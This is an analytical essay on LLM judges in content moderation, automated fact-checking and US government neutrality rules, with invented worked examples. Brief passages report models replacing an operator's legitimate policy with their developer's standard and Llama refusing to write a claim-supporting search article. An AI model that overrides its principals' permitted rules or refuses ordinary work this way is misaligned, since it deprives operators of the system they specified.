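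Paschalides and colleagues also split each definition into separate questions, such as whether a post targets people for their identity and whether it is abusive, and combined the answers by a fixed rule. On three of the datasets, this improved classification in 6 of 30 comparisons and worsened it in 11. But splitting a policy shows which criterion decided the case. One small model had labelled almost every comment in a dataset as hate, and asking the separate questions corrected 1,255 of these mistakes. In 96% of the corrected cases, the model had classified the comment as abusive but not as an attack on anyone's identity. A moderator reviewing an appeal could use that information, even if overall accuracy is no better.

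Some changes in verdict may have little to do with what a definition means. James Padolsey of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tested about a dozen models and reports in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* that models changed their classification of the same ambiguous item nearly every time the prompt template or the order of the categories changed. The answer scale mattered too. One item averaged 1.68 for sexism on a scale from 1 to 5, but 3.17 when the options were the letters A to E.

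Padolsey gives few details about the number of items, so these figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary posts are affected. But they are a reason for platforms to run a control before crediting a new rule with changing their verdicts. A platform should reword the old rule without changing its meaning and count how many verdicts change.

### Judges that keep their own standard

A model can also interpret a policy correctly without applying it. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges an ordinary safety policy for requests to chatbots and then changed it. One new version classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classified every mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, including a neutral question about where to find help. On a set of requests in French, Arabic, Korean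 and Japanese, the new policies required the judges to change more than 15% of their verdicts, but the judges changed 5% on average.

To find out why, the researchers kept the rules but removed all mention of safety, asking the judges to sort requests into "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe". The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts, though still fewer than they should have. So they could apply much of the new policy, but did so less often when the labels were words that already had a meaning from their training. "Hateful" and "misinformation" may well be such words, although the researchers did not test political content.

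Most judges also correctly applied an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. The exceptions included the Claude models and two specialised safety judges, which did poorly on dangerous requests unrelated to sport, which the policy counted as safe. Departing from the policy in such cases can be useful, because a judge that labels bomb instructions safe whenever its prompt defines them that way is easy to misuse. But if a platform has an unusual but legitimate policy, such a departure partly replaces the platform's standard with the developer's.

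An ordinary accuracy test would probably not reveal this. Under the original policy, the judges were about as accurate without the definition as with it, presumably because the definition resembled what their developers had taught them. A platform that tests a judge on such a policy cannot tell whether the judge is following the policy or happens to agree with it. It has to change the policy and check whether the right verdicts change. Judges that adapted well to one of the new policies tended to adapt well to the other, but they were not consistently more accurate than the rest.

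These results do not necessarily conflict with HateDecide, in which definitions changed up to 28% of verdicts, because a definition can change many verdicts without changing the right ones. The studies also used different models, and HateDecide compared verdicts with and without a definition, whereas Alloula and colleagues replaced one policy with another.

Instructions seem to work better when they help a model understand a post. Alloula and colleagues also gave the judges short explanations of recent slang and events, which improved their scores by about 10% on requests that depended on that knowledge. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) found something similar in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, which tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets. Their policy was the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA) definition of antisemitism, which many governments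 have adopted. Adding the definition alone made little difference to most models, while adding the IHRA's examples helped most of them but made two worse.

All the models improved when given a series of steps to follow. The most useful steps were to look for sarcasm and criticism, to ask whether the post's author was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it, and to consider the author's overall stance towards Jews. Comparing the post with the IHRA definition did not seem to help, and most models may have done better without that step.

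The IHRA definition also shows how a long policy with examples can leave a case undecided. One of its examples of antisemitism is the claim that the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavour, but its explanatory note excludes criticism of Israel "similar to that leveled against any other country". If someone posts that Israel, the United States and Australia are all racist projects built on stolen land, one model could remove the post because of the example, and another could keep it because of the note. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that some people see a contradiction here. Both models have applied the policy correctly unless the platform has decided which passage takes priority.

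### Slurs that a community has reclaimed

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur against them by using it with pride or affection. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether moderation systems can recognise this. They used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, which target Black people, gay people and women. At least five members of the targeted community had annotated each post, and Chance and Chang used the majority's view of whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory.

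None of the eight systems agreed well with the annotators, and neither did Perspective API. Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and for the anti-Black slur nearly every system scored below chance. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, classified every reclaimed use as harmful. The test is slightly unfair to WildGuard, which its developers designed to check conversations with chatbots. The annotators also had an advantage, because they were told to suppose that the author belonged to the group. A platform often doesn't know who the author is, and rewording its policy can't supply that information.

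The researchers then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 improved, but Llama 3 got worse. WildGuard and Meta's Llama Guard 3 could not be steered by the prompt, so a platform that uses them cannot fix such a mistake by rewriting its policy. Chance and Chang conclude that how reclaimed slurs are moderated depends less on a platform's stated policy than on which vendor it uses. They consider this a governance problem as well as a model quality problem.

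Google's ShieldGemma improved most after the researchers added a sentence to its policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The probability of a violation that it assigned fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang describe this as a uniform drop that did not help the model tell the two apart. That seems a little harsh, because the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed uses, where a drop was correct. But the new sentence also made ShieldGemma more likely to miss real abuse.

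The definitions had a clearer effect on the models' explanations. The models repeated words from the prompt, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", and used some terms from the definition of reclaimed use to explain why a post was derogatory. An explanation that repeats the policy's language is therefore weak evidence that the policy determined the verdict.

### One post, one policy and two models

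In this invented example, a platform has the rule: "Do not compare groups of people to animals, pests or disease. Criticism of policies is allowed." A user writes: "Another boat landed last night. This infestation won't end until we close the border." Model A classifies "infestation" as a description of the people on the boat and removes the post. Model B classifies it as a description of the arrivals in general, made as part of an argument about border policy, and leaves the post up. The first sentence of the rule can justify removing the post, and the second can justify leaving it up.

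The author appeals, which the EU's Digital Services Act entitles users of most platforms to do. If the platform sends the appeal back to model A with the same policy, the author will almost certainly lose, and may receive a fluent explanation that quotes the rule. Model B would restore the post, and a human reviewer might restore it or uphold the removal.

Now suppose that both models judge the same million posts. All the numbers here are invented too.

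| | Model B keeps | Model B removes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A keeps | 970,000 | 2,000 | 972,000 |
| Model A removes | 18,000 | 10,000 | 28,000 |
| Total | 988,000 | 12,000 | 1,000,000 |

The models agree on 98% of posts, although kappa is only 0.49. If the platform replaces model A with model B, B leaves up 18,000 posts that A would have removed and removes 2,000 that A would have left up.

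Appeals would correct little of this. Suppose that the platform uses model A, users appeal 5% of those 18,000 removals, and human reviewers restore half of the posts they see. The 900 appeals would restore 450 posts and leave 17,550 hidden. The 2,000 posts that only model B would remove get no appeal because they are still up, and the people they offend can only report them.

If 15,000 of the 18,000 posts call for tighter borders, the choice of model has a political effect. That doesn't show that model A has a political leaning, because supporters of tighter borders may use this kind of metaphor more often. The platform could test model A with a matched post: "Another busload of nationalists arrived last night. This infestation won't end until we ban the marches." If model A removes this post too, it is probably applying the rule broadly. If it keeps the post, it may have a leaning, and the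 platform should test more pairs.

The platform could also add a sentence to the rule: "A metaphor for an event counts if readers would naturally apply it to the people involved." If this settled all 18,000 cases in favour of removal, model B should change its verdict on every one. If it made only a third of those changes, roughly as the judges did in the study by Alloula and colleagues, 12,000 posts would still depend on the choice of model. The added sentence would still be worthwhile, because the platform could now measure those 12,000 verdicts as errors, and model B would be the worse choice on technical grounds.

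### Human moderators disagree too

Defenders of AI moderation can reply that people would not give consistent verdicts on these posts either. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared verdicts on ten real AOL comments from the automated system that first sorted them, the professional moderators who made the final decisions, and 863 registered users who answered a survey. The automated system and the professionals disagreed on four of the ten comments, including both examples of hate speech. The professionals blocked half of the comments, while users wanted to remove about a third.

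Users also disagreed with each other. On one of the hate-speech comments, 50.3% wanted to leave it up. In about a third of all decisions to keep a comment, users said it was toxic but not toxic enough to remove. They often agreed with those who would remove it on what the comment was like, but disagreed on how bad a comment must be before a platform hides it.

Ten comments are too few to estimate how often people and models disagree, and the company that runs the comment system selected the users and conducted the survey. The automated system's decisions were also provisional, because a moderator still checked the comments it published. But the study shows that "as good as a human" is an incomplete standard, because a model that matched the professionals would have blocked comments that most users wanted to keep.

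So disagreement between models is not in itself a reason to return to human moderators, but human disagreement has different effects. Suppose the platform in the example sends its 20,000 disputed posts to human moderators, half of whom apply the rule as model A does and half as model B does. If each post goes to one moderator at random, they will remove about 10,000. Two users who write the same words may get different verdicts, which is unfair to the one whose post is removed. But neither reading prevails across the platform, and an appeal to another moderator has a real chance of success. If the platform used model A instead, it would remove 18,000 of these posts, and an appeal to the same model would produce the same verdict.

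Meta is right that consistency is valuable, and model A treats users who write the same thing more equally than a divided group of moderators would. That is a good argument for model A if the people who wrote the rule meant it the way model A applies it. If they never considered the question, the platform has applied model A's answer to everyone without deciding whether it agrees. Using a second model to find such questions need not be expensive. At the prices Paschalides and colleagues paid for short texts, a second verdict on a million posts would cost about $33 with Jev, the best of their decision models on three of the four datasets, or about $1,180 with GPT-6 Sol.

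## Automated fact-checking and the question of a correct answer

Fact-checking should be the best case for the technical view. The number of people on a boat doesn't depend on how someone reads a rule, unlike the question of whether "infestation" insults them. If one judge accepts the figure of 40 and another rejects it, one of them is wrong, whatever anybody thinks about immigration.

Most political claims are harder to rate as true or false. Suppose someone says "Crime has doubled under this mayor" when burglaries have doubled since the mayor took office but total recorded crime has risen by 8%. Before a fact-checking system can rate the claim, someone has to pick it out of thousands of others, find the figures, and decide which sources to trust and whether the evidence is sufficient. The judge then has to choose a label, and "false", "half true" and "misleading" are all defensible, even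 though nobody disputes the two figures.

### Choosing the claims

Most claims that professional fact-checkers publish verdicts on turn out to be at least partly wrong. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a count in which 11% of verdicts from the American site PolitiFact and 29% from Snopes were "true" or "mostly true".

Users of X seem to doubt a different mix of claims. They can tag xAI's Grok in a reply and ask "is this true?", and Wack and Warren collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. Grok rated as true 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict. Those verdicts can be wrong, but when the researchers had a model from the AI search company Perplexity check a sample, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, excluding posts it could not resolve.

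The mix of true and false claims in a test can determine which judge scores higher. Suppose a strict judge catches 90% of false claims and accepts 80% of true ones, while a lenient judge catches 80% of false claims and accepts 95% of true ones. If 10% of the test claims are true, the strict judge is right 89% of the time and the lenient one 81.5%. If half are true, the lenient judge is right 87.5% of the time and the strict one 85%. An operator who tested both on an archive like PolitiFact's could therefore pick the judge that does worse on X, where the mix of claims may be different.

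A more representative test set would fix that problem, but it would not settle which claims deserve a check. A platform could check the most widely shared claims, the most harmful ones or equal numbers from each party, and each policy would expose different politicians to scrutiny. X applies one such policy in Community Notes, where volunteers write short notes on posts and rate one another's notes. It displays only notes that call a post potentially misleading. In Wack and Warren's sample, contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts that users had questioned, but X had no way to show these notes under the posts.

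### Finding evidence and trusting sources

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested how much a model's verdicts depend on the evidence it receives. They drew claims from PolitiFact's archive, from 2007 to October 2024, and asked 15 models to give each claim one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or "Not Enough Information". The main comparison covers 6,137 claims.

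The researchers measured the model's agreement with PolitiFact using the F1 score. For each of the six labels, this score combines how often PolitiFact agreed when the model used the label with how often the model used the label when PolitiFact did. They then averaged the six scores. An average of 1 means perfect agreement.

Working from memory, standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Models that reason at length before answering did little better. Reasoning added 0.06 on average where it helped, and one Gemini model did slightly worse with it. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and its smaller version's by 0.35, but Gemini models scored lower with search than without and rarely cited a page.

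DeVerna and colleagues then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's own articles and gave each model the summaries closest to the claim. Scores rose by 233% on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90. The researchers conclude that these models are limited mainly by access to the right information rather than by reasoning.

The experiment does not quite support that conclusion, because every summary included PolitiFact's verdict. The matching summary was among the first six results for 98% of claims, so a model could score well by copying the verdict. Matching claims to existing fact-checks is still useful, since politicians repeat themselves, but it shows little about how a model would handle a claim that nobody has checked.

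The models in the study also date from 2025 or earlier, so their low scores are a poor guide to how current models would do. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a more recent test in which chatbots did "surprisingly well" on 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had pushed since December 2025. However, state propaganda with a documented rebuttal is easier to judge than a politician's selective use of crime statistics.

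DeVerna and colleagues also examined the sources that OpenAI's search models cited. The company NewsGuard rated most of them reliable, but they tended to lean left. The pattern remained when the researchers left out PolitiFact, the most cited source. They measured leaning by whether Democrats or Republicans shared a site on Twitter, so the measure describes a site's audience rather than its content. An official health agency would count as left-leaning if mostly Democrats linked to it. The researchers leave open whether the pattern comes from the models, the search engine or a real link between accuracy and leaning.

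The choice of sources may affect accuracy too. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots on the same model, GPT-5.1. One was told to search left-leaning outlets and reflect a left-leaning view, and the other to search right-leaning outlets and reflect a right-leaning view. Both had to cite fact-checking sites where possible. Across two experiments, the left-leaning chatbot correctly labelled 88% to 91% of true headlines, and the right-leaning one 80% to 86%. The design cannot separate the effect of the sources from that of the instructions. The study also treats verdicts from fact-checkers and reporting from Reuters and the Associated Press as correct, which a critic of those organisations would dispute.

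A slanted search does not always lead to a slanted verdict. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied a system in which Llama 3.1 writes an imaginary fact-checking article about a claim. The system uses this article as a search query, and a model then judges the claim based on the documents the search finds. For each of 500 claims, they had Llama write one article supporting the claim, one refuting it and one that was balanced.

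The supporting and refuting articles led to noticeably different evidence. The number of documents on both lists divided by the number on either was 0.42. If the lists were equally long, about 59% of the documents on each were also on the other. The final verdicts still remained stable, which is reassuring, but the system searched a collection of sentences from fact-checking sites, where a query slanted either way would probably still find the answer. A search of the open web offers less protection against a slanted query.

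Llama also sometimes refused to write the supporting article when it judged a claim false. Bakke and Heggelund consider this a built-in negative bias, because the system then searches more for evidence against the claim than for it. If the model's judgment is out of date, the search is less likely to correct it.

Changing the evidence itself lowers accuracy far more. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, gave small models fact-checking articles without the sentences that reveal the verdict. Llama 3.1 8B was 80% accurate on English claims. Shah then altered details in the most relevant sentences, and accuracy fell to 17% in the more severe version. A judge that follows its evidence should change its verdict when the evidence changes, although Shah treats the drop as a failure. The weakness is that the model had no way to notice the tampering,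 whereas a human fact-checker could phone the statistics office to check.

### Sufficient evidence and the choice of label

A judge can also decline to give a verdict. When Bakke and Heggelund had Llama rate the 500 claims from memory, it answered "not enough evidence" for 235 (47%). With retrieved documents, the system gave that answer for only 12. The first figure is not necessarily a fault, because caution is reasonable for a small model with no documents. As Rudner argued, how much evidence is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which the documents alone cannot determine.

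Among judges that give a verdict, much of the disagreement concerns the middle of the scale. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) analysed 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. On posts that both rated, the two agreed 52.6% of the time. In another 13.6% of cases, one rated the post true and the other false. These contradictions made up fewer than three in ten of the disagreements, and the rest were less sharp.

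People who read the same fact-check can disagree about whether its verdict is mixed. Wack and Warren had two people sort 100 of Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined. The two agreed on 84% of all the answers, but on 99% of those that both had classified as either true or false. Perplexity's model also gave a definite verdict on 167 of the claims that Grok had rated mixed, and it rated 100 of them accurate.

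A system with only two labels hides these differences. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-3 matched PolitiFact on nearly 70% of claims when the only options were true and false. On the six-point scale, it matched 10% of the claims rated "True" and 47% of those rated "Mostly True". If an operator counts "half true" as false, the party that exaggerates more will look less honest, and the party that makes up more claims will look better by comparison.

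"Misleading" raises a further problem because it can apply to a true statement. If the mayor's opponent had written "Burglaries have doubled", the figure would be correct. To call the post misleading, a judge has to predict that readers will take it as a claim about crime in general, and decide that the author should have prevented this. A survey of what readers infer can test the prediction, but how much context a politician owes them is a question of values.

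### Matching professional fact-checkers

Researchers usually count a verdict as correct if it matches a professional fact-checker's. But in a sample of 100 posts, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. Grok's bot agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the versions of Grok available to developers agreed with them more often. Wack and Warren report later figures from the same project, based on 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3%.

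By this measure, Grok-3 agrees with the fact-checkers about as much as they agree with each other. The measure cannot show much more than that, because the fact-checkers disagree with each other on four posts in ten. Even a judge that was right about every post would fall well short of 100% agreement with them.

An operator who selects a judge for its agreement with PolitiFact also adopts PolitiFact's choice of claims, its interpretation of ambiguous ones and its boundaries between six labels. A model that matches PolitiFact will not reassure someone who believes that PolitiFact leans left. Writing a new answer key does not avoid the problem either.

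Issues & Insights (2026), an opinion site, tested chatbots with 100 questions designed to elicit falsehoods from the left and the right. It reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude repeated more falsehoods from the left, while Grok repeated more from the right. According to the site's answer key for a question on child hunger, a child goes hungry because of poverty in 0.19% of American households with children on an average day, and media outlets have vastly overstated the rate.

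The calculation may well be sound. But the share of households in which a child goes hungry at some point in the year would be higher, and the share that struggle to afford food would probably be higher still. A model that gives one of these figures has used a different definition of the problem. That would be an error if the question specified "on an average day". But a question that asked only about "child hunger" would leave the definition open, and the answer key would have chosen one.

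In a similar case, PolitiFact rated as "Mostly False" former US vice president Mike Pence's claim that American abortion law was "more aligned with China and North Korea than with Western nations in Europe". How late in pregnancy each country allows abortion is a matter of record, but which features of a law make two countries "aligned" is partly a matter of definition. Whether the comparison is a reason to change the law is a dispute about values.

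A fact-checking system can separate these parts by giving a verdict on the record and stating the definition it used, without judging the moral conclusion. In the mayor's case, it could report both crime figures without a label. Equal approval from both sides might be a suitable test of how the system describes the moral dispute, but not of its verdict on the record. However, a platform that reduces the reach of false posts needs a label, so somebody still has to turn the two figures into one verdict.

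### Community Notes written by AI

Community Notes uses a different standard, in which an algorithm displays a note when people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Since September 2025, X has let developers' AI systems write notes under the same rules. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the largest of these, the Community Writer, which their own team at SpaceXAI built on Grok models. In June 2026, it wrote 52% of the notes that X displayed.

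People therefore still decide which notes appear, but the AI system strongly influences which notes they can rate. One component predicts which posts are likely to earn a helpful note, and another deletes proposed notes that are unlikely to succeed. This saves volunteers' time, but it probably also steers the system away from claims on which the two sides cannot agree. *Request a Note* (2025) found that notes on political topics tended to get lower helpfulness scores, so optimising an AI note writer for approval could lead it to avoid those topics.

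Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using more than 108,000 ratings. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, and the difference was similar for left-leaning raters. For right-leaning raters, the same analysis implies a difference of only about 0.01. Li and Bakker say the AI notes' advantage extends across the political spectrum, which is accurate for the averages but obscures how much smaller it was among right-leaning raters.

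The sources may be part of the reason, though the study does not test this. The AI notes cited Reuters in 7.7% of cases and Snopes in 3.9%, compared with 1.6% and 0.7% for human notes. Human notes cited X itself most often, in 18.7% of cases. An AI writer that relies on professional fact-checks cannot easily replace the people who produce them. The 29 fact-checkers in *Fact-checking at a crossroads* also see AI note writers as support for their work, not a substitute for it.

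Li and Bakker grouped the raters by political leaning but not the people who wrote the posts, so their results do not show whether AI notes treat the parties alike. They also found that the AI writer had trouble recognising checkable claims. Among people who found fault with a note, 36.6% said the AI notes were not needed, compared with 25.7% for human notes. Often the AI had taken a joke or a personal opinion literally. R Street, a think tank, also reports that the most common criticism of AI notes was that they were not needed, and attributes this to a system that selects posts even when they make no factual claim.

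A rejected note can still have political effects. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a draft AI note that wrongly dated an MSNBC video of a large Boston protest to 2017. X never approved the note, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz used the note in a post that has since disappeared.

### When one party's posts fail more often

Renault and colleagues found that both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate. A critic could take this as evidence that the models lean left, and a defender as evidence that these accounts post more false claims. The gap alone cannot show who is right, because the share of a party's claims that a judge flags depends on both:

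share flagged = (share false × share of false claims flagged) + (share true × share of true claims flagged)

Here are two invented judges that produce exactly the same gap:

| | Claims that are false | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | All claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without a leaning, party A | 40% | 90% | 10% | 42% |
| Judge without a leaning, party B | 20% | 90% | 10% | 26% |
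| Judge that favours B, party A | 30% | 91% | 21% | 42% |
| Judge that favours B, party B | 30% | 75% | 5% | 26% |

To tell them apart, researchers need to know which claims are true without relying on the judge. They can use fact-checkers' verdicts, but any political leaning in those verdicts would affect the comparison. A cleaner method is for researchers to write the claims themselves. For example, they could take unemployment figures that both parties accept and write equal numbers of true and false statements favorable to each side, keeping the errors the same size. They could then randomly attribute each statement to a Republican or a Democrat.

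This design makes the parties' claims equally accurate, so any systematic gap in how they are judged must come from the judge. Hiding names should remove a gap that depends on who is speaking, but it will not remove one that depends on which side the statement makes look good. The design's weakness is that clear numerical claims leave little room for a political leaning to affect the verdict, so a judge could pass this test and still be unfair about what is "misleading".

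Another approach is to ask people from both sides. An earlier study by Renault, Mosleh and Rand examined Community Notes on English-language posts from January 2023 to June 2024, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. Raters with differing views found 10% of the notes proposed on Republicans' posts helpful, compared with 7% of those on Democrats' posts, Wolfson College, Oxford reports. If note writers had been attacking Republicans on weak grounds, these raters should have rejected a larger share of the notes on Republicans' posts.

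The researchers consider this strong evidence of a real difference in misinformation sharing. It does make that explanation more plausible, although the raters are volunteers and might share a political leaning. People also wrote the notes before X admitted AI writers, so the result cannot rule out a political leaning in Grok or Perplexity. Reward models trained only to prefer true statements still tended to favour left-leaning ones, so a model could exaggerate a real difference.

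The posts in the Grok and Perplexity study were not a random sample either, since both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to request checks on Republicans' posts. Nobody knows how accurate the unchecked posts were. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how even an unbiased platform policy will penalise one side more often if that side shares more misinformation. In that case, choosing a judge because it flags both parties equally would mean accepting more errors for one of them.

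### Corrections from a model on the other side

He, Horne and Nevo used their two chatbots and 705 American adults to test whether people believe only the models that share their politics, in which case a fair judge would persuade just half of its audience. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and then rated it again. They used both chatbots in the first experiment. In the second, they chose one after seeing examples of the outlets it would search.

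| Headline and chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Political distance from the chatbot did not affect how far trust in false headlines fell. It mattered only for true headlines that were uncomfortable for the participant's side, where a politically distant chatbot raised trust less than a moderate one did. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) reports a similar result for fact-checkers whose politics were openly labelled. Their warnings lowered the perceived accuracy of fake news from 3.31 to about 2.3, whichever side the fact-checker was on.

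Reactions may differ when the chatbot is a well-known brand. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reactions to Grok's fact-checks split along party lines when participants knew that Grok had written them, but reactions to Perplexity's did not. Grok has a public political reputation, whereas participants in the chatbot experiment had to infer a political leaning from a list of outlets and the answers.

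People also prefer a checker from their own side when they can choose one. In the second chatbot experiment, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. This preference matters because the chatbots can be wrong. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by about one point, more than when a chatbot correctly identified a false headline.

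## Who is answerable for the choice of judge under current rules

Current law regulates some uses of LLM judges but barely regulates the choice of judge. In the United States, the federal order on political neutrality and its guidance apply to companies that sell models to the government. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) holds platforms responsible for their automated moderation, whichever model they use. Neither the US order and guidance nor the DSA's main articles on moderation require anyone to name the model that makes the judgments.

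### What the US government asks of vendors

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It directs federal agencies to buy only LLMs developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, putting accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that LLMs are "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of such a dogma. Developers also must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

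That last requirement concerns a developer's intentions, which a test like Anthropic's cannot measure. A model may have picked up a leaning in pretraining that nobody intended, so a low score for even-handedness doesn't prove a breach. A developer that deliberately gives its model a conservative or progressive outlook could argue that it meets this requirement by publishing its instructions to the model, because the order allows that form of transparency. The developer would have more trouble arguing that the model is a nonpartisan tool.

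Guidance followed in December 2025 from the White House budget office, whose director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request four things from every LLM vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which often summarises the training, the known risks and the test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials
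- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency may ask for more, including the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests. Vought gives the example of testing pairs of prompts on political topics. The guidance doesn't specify who or what should grade the responses, so a vendor could describe its prompts in detail and leave out the grader, as Anthropic did when it reported new scores in April 2026. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticizes the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

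The guidance also covers any LLM that an agency buys for use as a judge, for example to moderate comments on its website. But the evidence it calls for mostly concerns what the model writes, which is a poor guide to how it grades. Agencies don't have to request this evidence for models they get under a free open-source licence, although they should still check those models. Buying a compliant model also doesn't settle how an agency may use it. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reports that no federal acquisition rule governs how agencies use AI to evaluate companies' bids.

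The order remains in force, and the guidance runs until 11 December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, later drafted contract terms. It issued the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March 2026 and a second in June. According to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*, GSA announced the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. The law firm Wiley Rein's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording may still change.

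The neutrality terms changed a good deal before the final version. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two drafts, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the final version.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure neutrality and truthfulness | Ensure both | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
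| Ideological content | Bans manipulation in favour of dogmas "such as" DEI | Bans it without naming DEI | Drops the ban on embedding partisan judgements |
| Government's own automated tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suspension of the model | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |

The final clause mostly drops the requirement to be neutral but keeps the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". The passage Will quotes does not specify a grader, a rubric or a passing score, and it lets the government add any other factors it chooses.

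Under either draft, a vendor might learn little about such a test. The March draft did not require the government to disclose its methods. The June draft, Pullin and colleagues explain, required disclosure only if the government cited biased AI as its reason for acting against the contractor. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes this as a meaningful improvement, because the government also had to give specific written notice and a chance to fix the problem before it could charge the contractor for removing the model.

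### One model, two results

Suppose an agency will buy a chatbot only if at least 90% of its paired responses are even-handed. In Amayuelas and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4-mini passed 97.2% of the pairs and Gemini-3-Flash passed 85.9% of the same pairs, so a chatbot with that record would qualify under the first judge but not the second.

The vendor uses GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, reports 97% and describes its method as testing prompt pairs on political topics. The agency accepts the result and signs the contract. Later, it runs its own test with Gemini as the judge, gets 86% and suspends the chatbot. The vendor supplied the kind of evidence the guidance mentions, and the final clause allows the suspension. Neither the order nor the guidance determines which result counts.

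The vendor could reply that half-hearted essays for one side do not show that it intended any bias, and the agency could answer that a neutral tool would not write them. They would be arguing about what counts as help. The choice of grader has already settled that question, without either party having to defend the answer.

This gap also gives vendors an incentive to look for a favorable grader. A company could try five graders and report the result from the most lenient one, without publishing a false number. An agency that wanted to get rid of a vendor could likewise report the result from the strictest one.

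Reporting changes to a model raises a similar problem. Under the final clause, a contractor has seven days to tell the government about a material change that materially increases bias in the model's outputs. But the contractor has to measure the bias first, and if it replaces its grader when it changes the model, a more lenient grader could hide the increase. Dussert criticizes the assumption that a system that passed an assessment once will still comply later, calling it a "compliance fiction". Here, the contractor could miss the change even if it kept reassessing its model.

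### Should the government test for neutrality?

The main argument in favour, given in the order itself, is that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but is obliged not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Public money comes from people of all parties, and officials may use the models to answer citizens' questions or draft decisions about them. A buyer of any other product may set requirements and test whether the product meets them. An agency that tests nothing is still making a value decision, because it accepts whatever leaning the cheapest vendor's model has.

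Critics worry that the state would then define neutrality. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who supports testing for bias but objects that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". The phrase could let officials call a view ideological and then refuse to work with a company whose model expresses it. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, considers the neutrality requirement technically and contractually unworkable.

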